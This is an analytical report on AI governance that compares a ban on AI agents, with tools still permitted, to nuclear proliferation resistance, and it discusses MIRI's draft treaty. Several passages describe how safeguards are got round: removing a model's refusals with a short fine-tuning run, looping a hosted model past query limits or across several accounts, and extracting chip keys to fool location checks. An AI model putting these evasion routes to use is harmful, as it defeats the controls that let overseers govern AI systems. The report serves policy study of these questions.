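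The mixtures gave somewhat more protection against thieves, who would need extra time, money and skill to purify them. Some were hotter and more radioactive, and so harder to carry, but the dose was too low to deter someone willing to be injured or killed. In several of these processes the plutonium is harder to measure than in PUREX, so a design can improve the rating for material type while making detection harder.

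Supporters see more promise. An expert committee reporting to the US Department of Energy thought research on UREX had "the potential for a major nonproliferation advance". The Good Energy Collective, an advocacy group, says pyroprocessing does not raise the same weapons concerns as PUREX. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) argues that the government and private companies can now deal with proliferation, cost and waste. Woo, Chirayath and Fuhrmann (2020) are more guarded in *Nuclear fuel reprocessing*. They note that the lack of a pure plutonium product seems to suggest a lower risk, and then examine how hard a pyroprocessing plant is to safeguard.

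Part of the disagreement is about whether to compare these processes with PUREX or with leaving spent fuel alone. They may be modestly better than PUREX, but even a "resistant" reprocessing plant adds risk compared with not reprocessing. The National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023) concludes that fuel cycles which separate weapons-usable material are riskier than using uranium once and disposing of the spent fuel, because the separated material is no longer mixed with the same highly radioactive waste.

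The dispute has commercial consequences. An opinion article in Scientific American describes plans for an American pilot plant that would process 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year and extract about a tonne of plutonium, or 125 of the IAEA's significant quantities. In May 2026 Scott Roecker, a former American nuclear security official, said the country should hold off on reprocessing until someone had addressed the proliferation concerns (Rorie, 2026, *Reprocessing “not ready for primetime” and poses proliferation concerns, Roecker says*). Companies are going ahead anyway, and World Nuclear News' *Newcleo, Curio team up for recycled nuclear fuel supply* (2026) reports an agreement in November to supply recycled material to a planned American fuel factory.

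People who assess nuclear fuel cycles largely agree that no technical arrangement would stop a state determined to get the bomb. Two big studies, one by the IAEA and one by the US government, reached that conclusion around 1980, and the National Academies likewise write that "there is no proliferation-proof fuel cycle". Their *Glossary and Acronyms* adds that people often take "resistant" to mean "proof".

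### What the developer builds in

AI developers have at least four intrinsic features to choose from: narrow training, filtered data, small size and an architecture without goals.

Narrow training is the simplest way to design a tool that resists conversion into an agent. Aguirre points out that a narrow system has to be retrained for each new task, so a program that only plays chess is very little help to someone who wants an agent that can run a business. Data filtering leaves the model general, but later training can undo its effects, and nobody has tried using it to limit agency.

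A small model usually makes a poor agent, so small size lowers the equivalent of material type. But a small model can also train and run on a few chips, so converting it costs less and is harder to notice. A small model may therefore be a good choice for limiting what a converted agent could do, but not for preventing the conversion.

Scientist AI is the best-developed example of an architecture without goals. This design might prevent an agent from emerging by accident, but a user could still supply the goals, and proliferation resistance is meant to hinder that kind of deliberate conversion.

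### What others impose from outside

Hosted access is already the usual arrangement for the strongest American models, and it lets the company refuse requests or close an account. A nuclear supplier has similar formal rights. The IAEA manual describes trade agreements under which the buyer needs the supplier's consent to pass material on or change its form. The supplier may demand the material back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement. But the supplier then depends on the buyer to return it, whereas a company can close an account without the customer's cooperation because the customer never had the weights.

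Verifying users' identities makes limits on hosted access harder to evade. If a company limits each customer to 200 questions a day but doesn't verify who they are, one person can open ten accounts and ask 2,000. Under licensing, the company itself may hold powerful model weights only if it maintains security and follows the rules, and inspectors can check whether it does.

None of these safeguards works well if somebody steals the model's weights. They also give outsiders little protection from the company that owns the model, which can do anything with it that its staff will go along with. Similarly, mixing the plutonium hindered the government that owned the plant less than it hindered thieves.

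#### Limits built into chips

Hardware-enabled limits are rules that a chip enforces itself. Aguirre would use them, alongside the law, to enforce his caps on computing power.

A chip could have a tamper-resistant meter that counts its operations and stops it when its licence runs out. Only the regulator could produce the digital signature needed to renew the licence. If each licence covered 10^21 operations, an H100 doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would use it up in 29 days. A country that left an agreement would lose the use of its licensed chips within about a month, which would reduce the danger from computing power accumulated during a pause.

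A chip's response time could also help to show where it is. Light travels 600 km in two milliseconds, so a chip that answers a signal from a trusted server within that time can be no more than 300 km away. A smuggler who took the chip to another continent could not fake a reply that fast from there, but might extract the chip's secret key and put it in another device near the server. Tampering of this kind is the main technical worry about all limits built into chips. The owner has the chip for years, possibly with help from a government laboratory, and has to defeat the protection only once for each chip, or once for all of them if the design has a common flaw.

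Even a perfect meter would do little to prevent the conversion of a tool into an agent. Nvidia's shorter fine-tuning run, at about 6 × 10^20 operations, would fit within one chip's monthly licence. The meter also couldn't be used to distinguish a chatbot from an agent, because the chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether a person reads the model's output or a scaffold runs it.

### Three designs compared

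The six measures can be applied to three systems that a tool-only regime might permit. The first is an open-weight chat model whose developer trained it as an agent and then taught it to refuse commands. The second is a Scientist AI that a customer is trying to convert but can reach only through a company's servers. The third is a protein-structure prediction model with public weights. The ratings are rough judgements made for this comparison, and the costs assume $3 per GPU-hour.

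| Measure | Open-weight chat model | Hosted Scientist AI | Narrow protein model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Low | Moderate | High |
| Cost | Very little | Fees for thousands of questions | $2 million to $21 million for chips, plus staff |
| Time | Hours to a week | Days, if the account stays open | 1 to 10 months with 1,000 H100s |
| Quality of the resulting agent | Good | Unknown | Depends on the new model |
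| Detection probability | Close to zero | High, if the company looks | Moderate |
| Detection cost | Prohibitive | Low | The same as for other large training runs |

To convert an open-weight chat model, the user has to remove its refusals with a short fine-tuning run and add a loop that runs it as an agent. Anyone with some programming skill and access to suitable chips could do this. The only outward signs would be a download, which thousands of other people have also made, and perhaps an ordinary bill for renting GPUs. To catch the conversion reliably, a regulator would have to monitor what people run on private computers, and few countries would accept the expense and loss of privacy.

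**Hosted Scientist AI.** The customer could write a program that lists possible next actions, queries the predictor for how likely each is to achieve the goal, and carries out the best. Comparing 20 actions at each of 100 steps would take 2,000 queries, or ten days under a limit of 200 a day. The log would contain long runs of nearly identical queries about what to do next, so the company could detect the program with a fairly simple check and cut the customer off halfway through. A patient customer might reword the queries or spread them over several accounts, so user checks would matter too.

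The company could remove the limits on its own servers and run the same program in an afternoon. Only an inspector or a member of staff would be likely to find out. Nobody has built a Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models, so the quality of the agent is unknown. If the design works as intended, though, a Scientist AI would be very good at estimating the effects of actions, a skill that planning requires.

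A narrow protein model is easy to turn into an agent for protein research. A loop could have it assess a design, send the design to an automated laboratory and use the result to choose the next one. A general agent would need a new model, which would cost an estimated $2 million to $21 million to train, assuming 10^24 to 10^25 operations. A company, a rich university or a government could afford this, and buying and running the chips would leave sales records and an electricity bill.

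A person who wants a general agent would start with the system that is easiest to convert. A regime that permits all three systems is therefore only about as resistant as the most convertible one people can get, even though the protein model is hard to convert. Zentner reports a similar conclusion from a study of a proposed South Korean fuel cycle, which found that adding barriers does not ensure robustness, because robustness depends on how the whole system works.

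### Is AI's resistance almost wholly extrinsic?

For general models, resistance to conversion comes mostly from outside control. The limits that the chat model's developer added are easy to remove, and filtering would add only a little intrinsic resistance. Scientist AI would be protected from conversion by customers largely because a company keeps the weights and monitors how people use the model.

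General AI models are more like a centrifuge plant than like spent fuel. A centrifuge plant stays civilian mainly because it is inspected and its government chooses to keep it civilian, whereas spent fuel is difficult to handle in any country.

The protein model is the best example of resistance to conversion without outside control. Its weights are public in this comparison and nobody checks who uses them, but turning it into a general agent would still take millions of dollars and a new training run. It is like natural uranium before enrichment, with nearly all the work still to do.

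This kind of resistance limits a model's usefulness, since the model also can't help with contracts or software. It also applies only to conversion into a general agent. A protein model could still help someone design a pathogen, and Maiwald and colleagues found that filtered knowledge of viral proteins was easy to restore.

How much resistance counts as intrinsic also depends on what the system includes. The IAEA manual treats all of a country's declared nuclear facilities, from mines to waste stores, as one nuclear energy system. If an AI system similarly includes the chips it runs on, a hardware lock is an intrinsic feature that supports an extrinsic measure. A regime with locked chips could then have substantial intrinsic resistance even for general models, although the weights would be no harder to convert for anyone with an unlocked chip.

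### What survives the release of weights

Releasing a model's weights resembles a state's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Once inspection ends, the design of a reprocessing plant is the main technical obstacle left, and Bari and colleagues found that it might delay conversion by only days or weeks. But withdrawal requires three months' notice and involves one state, while a release takes effect for everyone who downloads the file, and the developer can't reverse it.

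| Extrinsic measure | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Gone, since users no longer need an account |
| User checks | Gone for the model, though cloud companies can still check who rents chips |
| Licensing | Still binds companies and public bodies, but is hard to enforce against individuals |
| Limits built into chips | Still work on large training runs and large-scale use |
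| Inspection | Still useful at large data centres, nearly useless elsewhere |

The release therefore removes the measures that had the best chance of stopping a small conversion. A company that hosts the model can see a suspicious loop in its logs and stop it the same day. None of the remaining measures can do that for a copy on someone's own machine.

Chip limits are the best counterexample, because they don't depend on who has the weights. Someone who wanted to run a million copies of a released model on 100,000 chips would have to ask the regulator for 100,000 new licences every month. The regulator could refuse, even though the model was free to download. The same limits would hinder anyone who wanted to start a much larger training run from the released model.

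Ordinary law would also still deter a bank or a hospital from using the model as an illegal agent, since such institutions have assets to lose and staff who might report them. Neither control would stop someone who needs only a few agents and doesn't mind breaking the law.

The chip limits also have to be in place before a model's release. A rule that covered only new chips would leave the millions already in use without limits. A popular model can spread around the world in a day, while replacing those chips would take years.

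## Whether the latency comparison supports or undermines a tool-only regime

Someone who downloads a general model can usually turn it into an agent within hours, and inspectors have almost no way to notice, so a regime that permits tools and forbids agents seems unworkable. But the nuclear comparison can also be used to defend the regime, because many states have stayed within reach of a bomb for years without building one. Another option, modelled on limits on enrichment, is to apply the rule earlier, before anyone has a capable tool to convert.

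### How scholars use the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Hatz argues that most uses of the analogy don't require the two technologies to be very similar, in reply to the common criticism that they are too different to compare. Researchers use the analogy to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and to identify mistakes to avoid. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

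Her conclusion is reasonable, but her selection of works favours it. She left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely, and people who think a comparison is useless rarely write a detailed study of it.

The differences she collects matter a good deal for a tool-only regime. AI is software, it changes quickly, private companies develop most of it, and governments have no shared sense of its danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. The release of trained weights also has no direct nuclear parallel, because anyone in the world can copy released weights and no state has ever made bomb material available that way.

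Hickey, whose work Hatz reviews, studied the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles and concluded that inspectors of AI will need technical ways to distinguish permitted systems from restricted ones. Under a tool-only regime, they would have to distinguish tools from agents, which is very hard because the two can have identical weights.

### The undermining argument

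The case against a tool-only regime has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A ban on a dangerous thing holds only if others can catch and answer a violation before it is complete.
2. People can turn an AI tool into an agent faster than anyone could catch and answer them.
3. Therefore, a ban on agents that permits tools will not hold.

Premise 1 is the timely-detection condition of nuclear inspection, and it is too strong as a general rule. Japan has separated plutonium that, by the IAEA's estimates, it could make into bomb parts before a monthly inspection could detect it, yet Japan has no bomb. Gan's model of a pause also supports this conclusion, since in his example a one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating. Tax authorities rarely catch fraud before it is complete, but the law still makes fraud less common.

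However, the premise is true if a single violation would be irreversible. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold this view of superintelligence, and write that a breakout by anyone cannot be allowed to happen "even once". They note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation treaty. By MIRI's standard for superintelligence, the treaty would have failed four times, but most people would still call it a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear states much lower than it would otherwise have been.

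Whether premise 2 is true depends on which tools the regime permits. It is true of open-weight general models that already have agent training, but not of narrow scientific models, which would need months of new training to become general agents. For hosted models, it depends on the company, which can cut off a customer's agent but could also turn the model into an agent.

So the argument defeats a regime that lets anyone download agent-trained general models and cannot tolerate even one violation. The argument is much weaker if the regime permits only hosted and narrow tools, or could survive some violations.

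### The supporting argument

Defenders of the regime can use the record of latent states:

1. Many states have been able to build a bomb fairly quickly and have not done so.
2. What held them back was their motives, inspection and fear of the response, rather than distance alone.
3. The same things could hold back people who have AI tools.
4. Therefore, a short distance from tool to agent need not defeat the ban.

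The nuclear record supports premise 1. It mostly supports premise 2, but the other restraints worked partly because building a weapon takes time. Even Levite and Dalton's threshold state needs three to six months to build a device, so its government has a reason to hold back if it expects rivals to act within those months. Someone who can turn an AI tool into an agent in an afternoon has less reason to fear being stopped.

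Most of the doubt is about premise 3. Nuclear restraint would carry over to AI only if there were few actors, violations were visible to others, demand for agents was weak, and there was time to respond after the first violation.

#### How many actors there are

Whitlark and Mehta count only 32 states that have ever had a working enrichment or reprocessing plant. Gan, whose own model has just two countries, cites an older finding in political science that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a lot at stake together.

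A simple calculation shows how much the number matters. If each of n actors independently has a probability p of breaking the rule in a given year, then:

chance of at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one violation is 2% for two actors and 28% for 32. With 10,000 actors, a violation is practically certain, and about 100 would be expected each year. Getting back to 28% would require each of the 10,000 to be about 300 times less likely to cheat. These figures are only illustrative because real actors influence one another, but ordinary levels of restraint won't prevent every violation in a very large group.

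Scher and colleagues estimated how many people a ban on AI research would affect, and their figures can also be used to gauge how many people could turn a tool into an agent. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, had 8 million users in April 2025. Training a leading model takes people from the first group, but many Hugging Face users could write the six-line loop that turns a tool into an agent.

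A tool-only regime that allowed only hosted access would resemble the nuclear case much more closely than one that allowed open weights, because regulators would have only a handful of companies to inspect, and those companies would monitor their customers.

#### Visibility, demand and response

A secret enrichment plant leaves more evidence than a scaffold that turns a model into an agent on a private computer. Again, the visibility condition holds reasonably well for hosted models and hardly at all for downloaded ones.

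Demand is a problem for both, since millions of people already use agents. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) draws a comparison with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that harm the ozone layer. He puts the market for those chemicals at around $10 billion, while the chip-maker Nvidia alone had a stock-market value of $4 trillion when he spoke. Market size and company value are different quantities, but he roughly estimates that the AI industry is about 30 times as large, so the financial incentive to oppose the rule is still much greater.

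As Scher points out, a misaligned superintelligence would kill its makers too, so any government that believes this has a motive for restraint that is missing in the nuclear case. This difference supports a tool-only regime, but it does not apply to the agents people want today, since nobody expects a coding agent to destroy the company that runs it.

A tool-only regime leaves countries very little time to respond to a violation, but some responses would also be very quick. If one country secretly turned its tools into agents, its rivals could do the same within hours of finding out. The violator's advantage would be brief, so a short conversion time makes cheating less rewarding as well as harder to catch. Countries usually can't respond in kind so quickly when a rival builds a nuclear weapon.

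Such a response also has to be worth making. In Gan's example, a country that restarts its own AI programme after catching a cheat regains 1.2 in strategic value and loses 0.8 through spending and extra danger, so its threat to restart is credible. However, this response restores the balance between rivals by ending the ban. It would deter a government that wanted an advantage, but it would not stop a criminal with a few illegal agents or undo harm the agents had already done.

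### One illegal agent and one illegal bomb

Nuclear inspectors try to detect the loss of enough material for a single bomb, because one bomb can destroy a city. A single illegal coding agent, however, may only fix software. The danger from most of today's agents depends on how capable they are and how many are running.

MIRI's draft agreement leaves groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. A group of 16 could run about 160 agents if each chip ran ten. That many competent agents might commit a lot of fraud, but they could not replace a country's office workers. A regulator worried about agents' effect on jobs could therefore ignore small violations and look for big ones, which need large data centres. For that regulator, the equivalent of a nuclear "significant quantity" would be many thousands of agents.

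This reasoning fails for very capable agents. A single agent skilled enough at breaking into computers might shut down a hospital or a power grid. An agent that can copy itself onto other people's machines would soon have many copies. And if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, one superintelligent agent is enough to cause a catastrophe.

A regime can therefore tolerate fewer violations as the permitted tools become more capable. If the best tool would make only a mediocre agent, a tool-only rule could work like most laws, with some violations and some punishments. If the best tool would make an agent that could escape human control, the rule would have to stop everyone who has the tool from turning it into an agent. This is a good reason to limit the capability of the tools themselves.

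### The relocating argument

Limits on enrichment follow the same reasoning, which can be set out like this:

1. When a permitted thing is very close to a forbidden one, nobody can reliably police the last step.
2. An earlier step is slower and easier to see, and nobody can reach the forbidden thing without it.
3. Therefore, the rule should limit the earlier step.

The non-proliferation treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment. The 2015 agreement capped Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Cochran would go further and deny most states the material altogether.

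In AI, premise 1 is well supported for general models with public weights. Premise 2 is true of new and more capable models, because training them takes thousands of chips. It is false of agents built from models that people already have, because developers have already completed the slow step, training, and nobody can undo it. Moving the rule upstream can therefore restrict agents built from future models but not those built from existing ones.

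#### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed upstream proposal is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It is meant to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. An Executive Council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under it would do most of the daily work.

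| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Giving an existing model more than 10^23 operations of further training | Prohibited |
| Other training above 10^22 operations | Requires approval and monitoring, and only methods on an approved list |
| Training below 10^22 operations | Permitted without oversight |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s together | Permitted only at declared, monitored sites |
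| Research on better general AI, decentralised training or better AI chips | Monitored or prohibited |
| Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis | Permitted |
| Running existing models | Permitted |

The technical body could make exceptions to the training limits for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

The 10^24 limit is strict compared with other proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten list three others, one with a limit of 10^25 and two, including Aguirre's, with a limit of 10^27. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the draft would forbid developers from repeating a training run that a company had already done. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict a model's capabilities before training it, and because better algorithms will make models trained at the limit more dangerous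 over time.

To enforce these limits, countries would have 120 days to find every group of more than 16 H100s and either move it to a declared site or declare the site it was already in. They would update a register of the chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to their destination. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve in writing before a training run above 10^22 operations could start. If they could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

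The research rules are meant to stop better algorithms from undermining these limits. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed in the draft, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train now would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling the inspectors. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggests that the computation needed to catch up with existing models may fall as much as sixtyfold a year. In that case, the same drop would take less than 14 months.

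#### What the draft does about agents

The draft's limit on further training would somewhat slow the conversion of tools into agents. A developer might have trained a general model with 10^26 operations, and without agent data, before the agreement began. If turning it into an agent took the same small share of extra training as Nvidia's model did, that training would take at least 1.4 × 10^23 operations, which is over the limit. Doing this secretly with 16 H100s would take about eight months, or between three and four months with the faster, lower-precision training that Scher and colleagues assume.

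But the leading models already have agent training and lack only a scaffold. The draft's definition of training methods excludes anything that leaves the weights unchanged, such as prompting, so it excludes scaffolds too. Its commentary would restrict research on better ways to run models, which might cover work on improved scaffolds, but using an ordinary one would be legal. The draft would let people keep the agents they have and stop companies from training much more capable ones, so it is not a tool-only regime.

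In 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that people could safely go on using existing AI because it did not obviously seem capable enough to help much in creating superintelligence. They warned that once AI was that capable, regulators would have to control the use of models as well as their training, and that controls on use would be far harder to verify. By November 2026, Zhou and colleagues had shown that leading models could, in twelve hours, train a coding agent as well as an expert recipe could. An agreement signed now would therefore probably have to restrict use from the start.

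Other upstream proposals focus more on changes to a model after training. Koopmanschap and Barten report that *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capability, however little computation it takes. This requirement could legally cover scaffolds, but it would not help inspectors find them.

#### Whether others could catch and answer a violation

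Moving the rule upstream would greatly reduce the number of actors regulators need to watch, from the millions of people who could write a scaffold to mainly some thousands of researchers and the owners of large groups of chips. The number of owners depends on the size limit. According to estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, the size needed for about 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A lower limit would therefore be safer, but regulators would have many more data centres to watch.

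The research ban is harder to check than the chip rules because it covers small projects that need few chips. Scher calls it one of the plan's weak points. Its best protection may be that relatively few people have the skills to do the research. The draft would have officials interview them, track where they work, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

A country under suspicion would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the Executive Council. But the Council makes these decisions by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let a 15-member council order an inspection by majority vote. The later version is probably easier for the two powers to accept, and it leaves them to rely on their own spies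 when they distrust each other.

The draft is unusually explicit about what happens after a violation. Countries would start with measures such as sanctions and could go as far as sabotage or military strikes on data centres. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three under the non-proliferation treaty, and hand over or disable its large groups of chips first. These provisions address the complaint that detection is useless without a response. But nuclear powers would have to accept that others may bomb their data centres, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States agreeing to that.

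Strikes would also work better against training than against agents. An attack on a data centre could stop a training run, but copies of a finished model might be on computers anywhere. Similarly, the attacks on Iran left inspectors unable to say where its enriched uranium was.

MIRI argues that the agreement could work without every country joining, as long as its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible for large training runs because the supply chain is concentrated, but much less plausible for agents made from public models, which people outside the agreement could run on chips they already have.

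Governments would also have to want such an agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, suggests that the United States and China begin with joint promises about the use of AI, then share information about their strongest systems, and only later negotiate verifiable limits. Some people in the industry support the early steps. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that about 1,337 employees of AI companies have asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, although this request falls far short of agreeing to stop.
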